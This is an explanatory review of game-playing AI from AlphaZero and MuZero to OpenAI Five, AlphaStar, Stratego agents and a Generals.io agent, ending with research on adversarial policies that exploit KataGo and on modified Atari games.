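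People argued most about the chess result. AlphaZero played Stockfish, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship with an approach similar to Deep Blue's. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 and relied on its network to choose them well. *truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none of 100 games played at one minute per move.

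Chess programmers objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. A fixed minute per move stopped it from saving time for difficult positions, an ability its developers had put a lot of work into. Critics considered the one gigabyte of memory it had for storing analysed positions far too little for its 64 parallel threads. It also had no library of openings, and the version was about a year old. The two programs ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether they had equal computing power.

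DeepMind answered most of these points in the version of the paper that *Science* published in December 2018. The new match had 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score fell from 64% in the first match to 57%, which by the Elo formula means its lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50. AlphaZero also won separate matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library. Whether the hardware comparison was fair remained a matter of opinion.

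### MuZero learns its own model of the game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and when the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced all three uses of the rules with predictions from a network. The work was published in *Nature* the following year.

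MuZero has three connected parts. The first turns the observed board into a set of activations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third computes move probabilities and a value from a hidden state. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the second part three times without producing a board position.

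Training takes a position from a recorded game and runs the model five steps forward along the moves that were played. At each step it compares the model's predictions with the search probabilities, the rewards and the eventual result. The hidden state only has to support the right predictions, so it need not resemble a board or even contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero's search moves through these states, which have no agreed meaning, so its activations may be even harder to relate to pieces and squares than AlphaZero's.

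MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It still received some information about the rules from its environment, namely which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won, although the paper's abstract suggests that it learned entirely without the rules. Inside its search, MuZero could consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, but the network soon learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its training games.

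The same method also worked on Atari, where no simple rulebook exists, though with the gaps that Agent57 later closed.

### How much does the search contribute?

"AlphaZero" can mean the trained network or the full program that runs a search with it, and the two differ greatly in strength. The table illustrates this with DeepMind's Go ratings for several versions of the 2016 AlphaGo, run on a single machine, and for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. The programs with search had about five seconds per move.

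| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo: policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo: search with playouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo: search with value network only | 1,655 |
| AlphaGo: search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo: search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo: search with both networks and playouts | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero: network alone, no search | 3,055 |
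| AlphaGo Zero: network and search | 5,185 |

In the 2016 program, the policy network alone and the search without networks were each rated around 1,500, but the complete program reached 2,890. Assigning a fixed percentage of its strength to either part would make little sense, because the search depends on good suggestions about where to look and good estimates of what it finds, and the network depends on the search to catch its errors.

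The AlphaGo Zero network was far better. Playing its most probable move every time, without looking ahead, it was rated 3,055, which is 89 points below the distributed version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Under the Elo formula, it would be expected to win about 37 of 100 games against that version and about 2 of 100 against the version that beat Lee. *truth from zero* puts the full AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would mean that those players rate below 3,700. If so, the network alone played at the level of a strong professional, and it was superhuman only when combined with search. The comparison is approximate, because most of these ratings come from games between programs and only a few games connect them to human players.

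Search raised the AlphaGo Zero network's rating by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. Nobody played that many games, and ratings this far apart depend on results against opponents in between. But a gap this large suggests that the search often picks a different move from the network's first choice.

Much of the network's strength also comes from search, because it was trained largely to copy search results. Once trained, it can reproduce some conclusions of earlier searches in a single calculation. With MuZero, the benefit of additional search during play depended on the game. In Go, it continued to improve when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Across the Atari games, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping after about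 100 simulations. MuZero still played well there with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its learned model is less accurate in Atari, so searching further ahead introduces more errors.

### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most players and researchers use open programs that follow the same design. Leela Chess Zero began in 2018 as a volunteer project whose members donated computer time for self-play. It won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish then adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, kept its fast traditional search, and regained the lead. The contest is therefore hard to treat as one between learned and hand-written chess knowledge. DeepMind gave some researchers access to AlphaZero's network, and they found traces of human chess concepts in it.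 Leela's networks are public, so anyone can look for similar things in them, including signs of look-ahead without search.

David Wu developed KataGo, the leading open Go program, while at the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. After training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier AlphaZero-style program that had trained on thousands of them for two weeks.

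KataGo learned faster partly because its network predicts not only the move and the winner but also the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board at the end. A game's result gives the network only one fact to learn from, while final ownership gives it one for each of 361 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo does not use these extra predictions to choose its moves.

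KataGo also runs a quick search on most training moves and a full one on the rest. The quick searches let it finish more games, which improves its estimates of who will win, while the full searches supply better moves to copy. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best balance may differ between games, since long Go games and chess positions do not benefit equally from the same split. Wu made further gains with inputs and techniques designed specifically for Go, putting back some of the knowledge that DeepMind had removed, because learning everything from scratch took so much computing power. Later versions used the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 513 for the original.

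### The 2026 handicap series

KataGo is now so strong that an even match against a human would be almost pointless, although opponents trained to exploit it have beaten it in unusual positions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said before facing KataGo in July 2026 that beating it in an even game was currently impossible, so the organisers gave him a two-stone handicap, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values this start at roughly 18 points. Analysis programs gave Shin a 99% chance of winning from there, but these estimates assume computer-level play for the rest of the game.

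Shin lost that advantage in the first game when he made a mistake in the lower-right corner, and he resigned after 245 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how he changed his opening for the second game. He played a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room for complications. He had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middle game he cut through a large group of white stones and came out ahead, and he won by 4.5 points.

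In the third game, Shin focused on securing territory and won by 11.5 points. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Besides the handicap, Shin had more time, with five hours per game plus overtime against KataGo's 20 seconds per move. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Even so, KataGo had 50 times as long per move as AlphaGo Zero had in its training games.

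Winning with two stones was impressive, because some analysts had thought that a top professional might need six against the best programs. But the match was only three games, and a player with a 35% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of them more than a quarter of the time. Shin had also spent months studying KataGo, and had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. He told The Korea Times that he still was not confident that he would beat KataGo consistently with that handicap.

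He thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and did not take desperate risks when it was behind. This fits the way it learned, because in self-play the opponent is as strong as the program, so a trick that only a weaker player would fall for rarely earns a reward. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, credited Shin's success to ten years of human practice with AI. He said that without that practice, the game would have been difficult even with three stones.

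## How did agents win games with hidden information and fast play?

Chess and Go programs search ahead from a position that both players can see in full, and they usually have seconds or minutes for each move. Many other games hide information, require fast play, or both. In Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces, the markings face away from the opponent, so neither side knows which enemy piece is the powerful Marshal and which is the Flag it has to capture. In video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, a "fog of war" hides whatever is far from a player's own units, and play continues while the players think.

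Hidden pieces make search difficult because a program that attacks an unknown piece cannot predict the resulting position. The best poker programs did something close to considering every possibility, which was practical because a player in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 different hands. Stratego has too many possible piece arrangements for this approach, more than 10³³ according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

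Even going through all of them would not show how good a move is. Suppose a player marches an unknown piece straight at the enemy. If the player only ever does this with the Marshal, the opponent will retreat, so the player can gain by sending a weak piece forward as a bluff. If the player bluffs constantly, the opponent will stand and fight. The value of the move therefore depends on how often the player would have made it with other pieces, whereas a good move in chess is good however often the player makes it.

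The best strategy may therefore have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to paper, but nobody can exploit a player who picks each option at random a third of the time. Simple self-play tends to cycle in such games. If one version of an agent mostly plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock, without any version being better overall than the last.

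Speed is a separate problem. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI's program acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. It chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions each time, and a tree search would have had only about an eighth of a second to compare them. Like DQN, the leading agents of 2019 therefore did not search during play and relied on a network trained to act well immediately.

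### Policy gradients and PPO

DQN estimated the value of every action and took the one with the highest estimate. This method is awkward with 80,000 actions, and it always chooses the same action in the same situation. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. AlphaGo's policy network learned this way from the games it won and lost in self-play.

Rewarding every move in a won game is crude, because some of those moves were probably bad. Later methods compare each result with an estimate of the total reward. The network produces this value estimate along with the action probabilities, and the *advantage* of an action is how much the result exceeds the estimate. If the estimated total reward is 5 before an action and 7 after it, the advantage is 2, and training makes the action more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely.

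The difficulty is deciding how far to go. A few lucky results can push the policy a long way, and since the new policy also collects the next batch of experience, a bad step is hard to undo. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple limit on the size of each step. Their method, PPO, computes a ratio r for every action in the batch, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It then adjusts the weights to increase the average of this term:

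min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the advantage and ε is the limit. If ε is 0.2, "clip" turns any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.2, the update has raised it to 0.3, and the advantage is 2. The ratio is 1.5, so the first product is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The term is the smaller product, 2.4. It would be 2.4 for any ratio above 1.2, so raising the probability beyond 0.24 in this update doesn't increase the term.

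Taking the minimum matters when an update has made a bad action more likely, as when the advantage is −2 and the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped product is −3.0 and the clipped one is −2.4. The minimum is −3.0, so the full penalty applies and pushes the action's probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is the untrained policy and 1 is the best result. PPO averaged 0.82 with a limit of 0.2. Without a limit, it averaged −0.39, because on one task training made the policy far worse than random.

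### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each control a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained a team for this game with PPO. OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, mostly weights. Most of the network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which let each hero's copy take account of enemies that had since disappeared into the fog. (OpenAI also looked in this memory for signs of plans.)

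A reward given only for winning would have come once in 20,000 decisions, so developers who knew the game wrote a reward that also counted events such as collecting resources and losing a hero. To keep the two teams competing, the program subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. The latest version of the agent played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Playing older versions made it less likely to forget how to beat strategies it had already overcome.

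The agent also had to connect its actions with rewards that came several minutes later. Berner and colleagues measure the agent's horizon, meaning how far into the future it took rewards into account, as T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When they continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often.

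PPO needs recent data, whereas DQN could learn from experience up to a million frames old. In smaller experiments on early training, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using data only a few minutes out of date slowed it considerably. OpenAI's machines therefore sent new experience about every 30 seconds of play, and up to 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) updated the network.

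Training took ten months, during which the game and OpenAI's code kept changing. About every two weeks, the team transferred what the network had learned into a modified version instead of starting again. After the project, they trained a second agent from scratch on the final set-up. This training took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original.

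OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It was the first AI system to beat world champions in an esport, but if two teams are evenly matched, a given team will win 2–0 a quarter of the time. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Almost half of the wins were games that the humans abandoned. Without those games its win rate is still 99%, although few of the opponents can have been anywhere near OG's level.

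All of these games used a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed a few items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts also controlled what the agent's heroes bought and the order in which they learned their abilities. OpenAI Five can fairly be called superhuman in the reduced game, although that judgement rests on only two games against the best team. The results are weak evidence of how well it would have played with the other 100 heroes.

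### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build a base and command an army of many separate units. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, because random play would almost never produce a sensible sequence of buildings and units. David Silver of DeepMind compared finding new strategies to looking for a needle in a haystack. During later training, AlphaStar also received statistics from human games, such as the order in which a player put up buildings, to keep it from straying from workable strategies.

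The second part of AlphaStar's training addressed the rock-paper-scissors problem. A StarCraft army that easily beats one opponent may lose badly to another, so an agent that only plays its latest self can forget how to counter older strategies. DeepMind therefore trained a large and growing group of agents against one another, called a *league*. The main agents tried to beat everyone. Others, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to fix. During training, AlphaStar's value network also received information about the whole map, including what the fog hid from the policy. This improved its estimates without giving the agent an unfair advantage in real matches, because the value network was not used to choose actions there.

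In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Critics objected that it could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. It also clicked with perfect precision. DeepMind had capped its actions, but only over periods of several seconds, so it could save them up for a critical fight and then act faster than any human could. DeepMind retrained it with a more restricted view, and Komincz won the rematch.

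The final version of AlphaStar had to view the game through a camera and could issue at most 22 commands in any five seconds. From July 2019 it played anonymously on the public European ladder, against people who had agreed to face it but did not know when they were playing it. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar did not beat the best professionals under these conditions. Grandmaster rank covers about 200 players in each region, and the strongest of them are well ahead of the rest. David Churchill, a computer scientist who organised StarCraft tournaments for programs, said that AlphaStar was not yet close to world-champion level. It was extremely strong, but not superhuman in the sense that OpenAI Five and AlphaZero were.

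### How much of the advantage is speed?

Racing tests reactions with very little hidden information. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI presented in *Nature* in 2022, drove cars in a PlayStation racing game by controlling the steering, accelerator and brake ten times a second. Like DQN, it reused old experience to learn. Its reward combined progress around the track with penalties for collisions and cutting corners, because racing drivers have to follow rules as well as drive fast. In July 2021 Sophy beat leading human drivers in solo time trials, but its team lost to four of them 86–70. After further work, Sophy won the rematch that October 104–52. It received a map of the track and precise data about the other cars, so it did not have to read the screen.

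OpenAI Five also received data directly from the game, about 16,000 values at a time, instead of a picture. Berner and colleagues chose this because rendering the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computation needed, and because they were more interested in strategy than in vision. They acknowledge that OpenAI Five saw all of this information at every step, while a human has to click to look at different parts of the map or check a hero's condition, but they doubt that this affected the comparison much. OpenAI Five also lacked a few small pieces of information that a human can get.

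OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for professional players. The agent's advantage was larger than these numbers suggest, because it reacted equally fast in every situation and never had to notice something in the corner of a crowded screen or move a mouse to it. No single limit on speed can make such a match equal, since quick reactions, accurate clicks and a complete view each help in different ways. Turn-based games provide the cleanest test because none of these advantages matters much in them.

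### Stratego from DeepNash to Ataraxos

DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022, learned Stratego entirely through self-play and used little search during play. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, which earned it a reputation as an expert-level player. Sokota and colleagues, who built its successor, argue that this record overstates its strength. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and the remaining opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

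One of those players was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has topped the rankings for more than 600 weeks. In 2025 he played 20 games against a new program, Ataraxos, and won one, drew four and lost 15. *Nature* published the result in October 2026. Niemeijer had time and incentive to look for weaknesses, because the games were spread over three weeks and he received $100 for every win on top of a $1,000 fee. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

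Ataraxos combines several networks with a search:

1. A *setup network* places its 40 pieces one by one before the game. It chooses each placement at random from learned probabilities, and surrounds the Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time, so an opponent cannot rely on finding it there.
2. A *policy–value network* gives every legal move a probability and predicts whether the game will end in a win, loss or draw.
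3. A *belief network* guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from what has happened so far. In self-play the true answers are available, so it can learn from millions of games. It guesses one piece at a time and takes its earlier guesses into account, so it can avoid giving the opponent two Marshals.

The first two networks learn through self-play with a policy-gradient method related to PPO. Ataraxos's main innovation is how it avoids cycling through the same strategies. Training rewards wins but also pulls the policy towards random play. At first this pull is strong and the policy changes in large steps, and both shrink over time. If the pull weakened too fast, the agent improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. If it weakened too slowly, the agent never reached its full strength.

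On each turn, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible versions of the hidden board. It tries its candidate moves on them, and lets the policy–value network play both sides for 40 half-moves. It then averages the predicted results for each move. AlphaZero would play the move that its search visited most, but a Stratego program that always played the move with the best average would be too predictable. Ataraxos instead makes one more small adjustment to its probabilities, much like a training step, and draws its move from those. Leaving out a weaker pull towards random play, the rule amounts to

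new probability ∝ old probability × exp(value / 0.02)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, and the search values them at 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.02 gives 2, so the odds of B over A grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. B's probability rises to about 65%, which leaves A with about 35%.

Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributes:

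| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy–value network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search 10 half-moves deep instead of 40 | 2,189 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random when guessing its pieces | 2,148 |
| Search with no pull towards the network's own probabilities | 1,733 |

The ratings of the search versions have a margin of error of roughly 25 to 45 points, so the small differences are uncertain. The search in the last row, which relies entirely on its own values, is much worse than no search because it finds moves that work only against the network's own style of play. The full search adds 123 points, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. In AlphaGo Zero, search added more than 2,000 points. Ratings are less reliable in Stratego, where luck and bluffing narrow the gap between players, but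 most of the strength in this game evidently comes from the trained network.

Results in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, support this. Without search, the network played 50 games against each of three of the world's four top-ranked players and won all three series. It beat one of them, Niemeijer, by only 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search, it beat him 31–14, with five draws, although he already knew its style.

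Ataraxos was trained on 16 H100 processors for a week, and its belief network on another four for four days. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, not counting the experiments before the final run. They estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, based partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. Ataraxos also learned from fewer games, about 160 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

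### The Generals.io agent

In Generals.io, two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. They see only the squares next to their own territory, and both move at the same time, twice a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with about 15 million parameters, roughly a tenth the size of OpenAI Five, to play the game. The network was trained with PPO, played only against the current version of itself, and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward.

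An untrained agent would hardly ever capture a distant general, so it would have nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two generals two to six steps apart, then moving them further apart in five stages as the agent improved. They also trained only on the quarter of decisions with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This skipped many positions where the outcome was already settled and there was little to learn, and it halved the time per training round. During matches, the program uses an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds. Once early training was over, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights.

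Training took seven days on four GPUs. Over two months in 2026, the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, which leaves no real doubt that it was the stronger player. It also beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18, though that is a fairly small sample. The agent needed about 32 milliseconds per decision on a laptop without a GPU, but the game accepts only one move every half-second from each player, so it could not win by acting more often. It still had a perfect record of everything it had seen, including the size of enemy armies that had moved out of sight, while a human has to remember these things.

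### What changed between 2019 and 2026

The most obvious change is that training costs less. OpenAI Five's training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, counting only the updates to the network. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. An H100 can do roughly one petaflop/s at its peak, so the main Ataraxos run cannot have used much more than 110 petaflop/s-days. That is not far below the 150 that OpenAI needed for its second agent in 2019, so much of the saving comes from better hardware and simpler games. Both 2026 teams also wrote their own simulators that run on GPUs. The Generals.io simulator can run over 40 million game turns a second on a single GPU, while OpenAI ran each Dota 2 game at about half its normal speed on ordinary processors.

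Hand-designed rewards are less necessary than they first seemed. An earlier Generals.io agent played recklessly and was easy to exploit when it trained only on wins and losses, so its developers added rewards for land and army size. Straka and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own method. The extra rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after one day of training but only about 90 after two, and the final agent did not use them. They expect the benefit to keep shrinking with more training, but have not tested this at full scale. Developers still build human knowledge into these agents in other ways. For example, the input to Ataraxos includes hundreds of grids of numbers, some of which record whether a piece has ever threatened, fled from or protected another.

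Neither 2026 agent needed a league or human games. Ataraxos's changing pull towards random play and the Generals.io agent's simpler bonus for varied choices were each enough to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar's league may still have been useful. Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison, and they chose Generals.io partly because it is much lighter and simpler to run than StarCraft II or Dota 2. StarCraft also has many more types of unit, each strong against some and weak against others, and in that kind of game an agent is most likely to forget how to beat earlier strategies.

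## Does beating champions mean playing well in every position?

Strong players reach only a tiny share of the positions that the rules of a game allow, so even a perfect match record is weak evidence of how well an agent plays in the rest. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo after reaching a position that its value network evaluated incorrectly for several moves. Researchers have since looked for such failures deliberately, by training opponents to find them in Go and by changing video games after training to measure how well the agents played the altered versions.

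### A beginner-level program that beats KataGo

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to exploit one particular agent, and it need not play well against anyone else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained two of them against KataGo. Each was a small network that started with random weights and learned much as AlphaZero did. But it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights. Each adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

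The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through the large area that KataGo controlled. People would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules used for the match, the stones prevented the area from counting as KataGo's. KataGo's network, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, passed, and lost. The adversary won 99.9% of these games. The researchers easily fixed this weakness by stopping KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

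Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the corrected program. The new adversary won by capturing a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that connects to itself in a ring. In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% within ten moves. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, which put it in danger of capture. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. They think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

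KataGo's developers measure search in *visits*, which correspond roughly to AlphaGo's simulations. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network at the time, without the correction for passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

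Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with anything over 128 visits. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, which had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, set deeper traps. In its wins against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. A search that relies on the network's faulty evaluations may not detect the danger until it looks as far ahead as the capture. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo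 still chose a losing move when given a billion.

The adversary is a poor player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank, and a novice on the team also beat it. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle, because they always make the higher-rated player the favourite. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a version trained with about half that amount won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

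### The same weakness in other programs

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs built on AlphaZero's design. These win rates are low, but a beginner-strength player should almost never beat either program.

People were much better at transferring the trick to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot available on the server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo needed to receive two stones in his 2026 series against a later KataGo. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The method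 cannot depend on a precise sequence of moves that confuses one set of weights, because a person can learn it from game records and use it against a different program.

To see how the ring affected the network, Wang and colleagues prepared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but both had the same best move and almost the same score. KataGo still evaluated some of these pairs very differently. The researchers then compared the activations. KataGo's layers consist of *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board. In the 26th of about 40 layers, breaking the ring changed two or three of the 256 channels across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels differed between this network and a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. They did not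 stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving the stone made no difference to it.

This links the channels to rings, but it does not show that the channels cause the mistake. The two networks already differed noticeably around layer 21, so the error may start earlier. Testing whether the channels cause it would require a *causal intervention*, in which researchers deliberately change the channels' activations and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a target for such an intervention.

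### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by adding hand-selected cyclic positions to its training. About 0.08% of self-play games started from one. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

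In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences of their own. The table shows the results of new cyclic attacks trained against each program.

| Program under attack | Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training with cyclic positions | 47% | – |
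| KataGo, December 2023 | 12 months | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 17 months, including positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program | Transformer network | – | 78% |

The extra training had not removed the weakness. The rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that Wu's defence was getting worse, because the attackers differed in how and for how long they had trained. The attackers of the 2023 and 2024 versions needed at most 13% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

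At 512 visits, the December 2023 version also lost 91% of its games to an opponent that did not use rings. This opponent set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back but could not, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This brought a dead group back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule makes illegal. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched for longer.

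In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were normal self-play. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last adversary, trained against that final version, won most games at 4,096 visits. For people, the rings in the different rounds were only slightly different and equally easy to deal with, but KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning a rule that covered the next.

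This defence did make attacks harder. A separate adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained without games against the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They were testing Wu's suggestion that KataGo's convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points, might have caused the weakness by learning a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. They estimate that the new program reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against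 professionals. Even with twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also beat it occasionally.

Convolutional layers are therefore not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to build a ring that neither side has learned to attack. If they are right, a varied league like AlphaStar's or the methods developed for Stratego might help, but the team has not tested either in Go. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the network Shin faced two years later.

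### Atari games made easier

Atari agents do not face an opponent that learns to exploit them, but small changes to a game can have a similar effect. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 games. They could not edit the games' code, which is not public, so their program changes values in the console's memory during play. Many of the variations should make the game easier, or at least no harder:

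- In Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can simply walk across the road.
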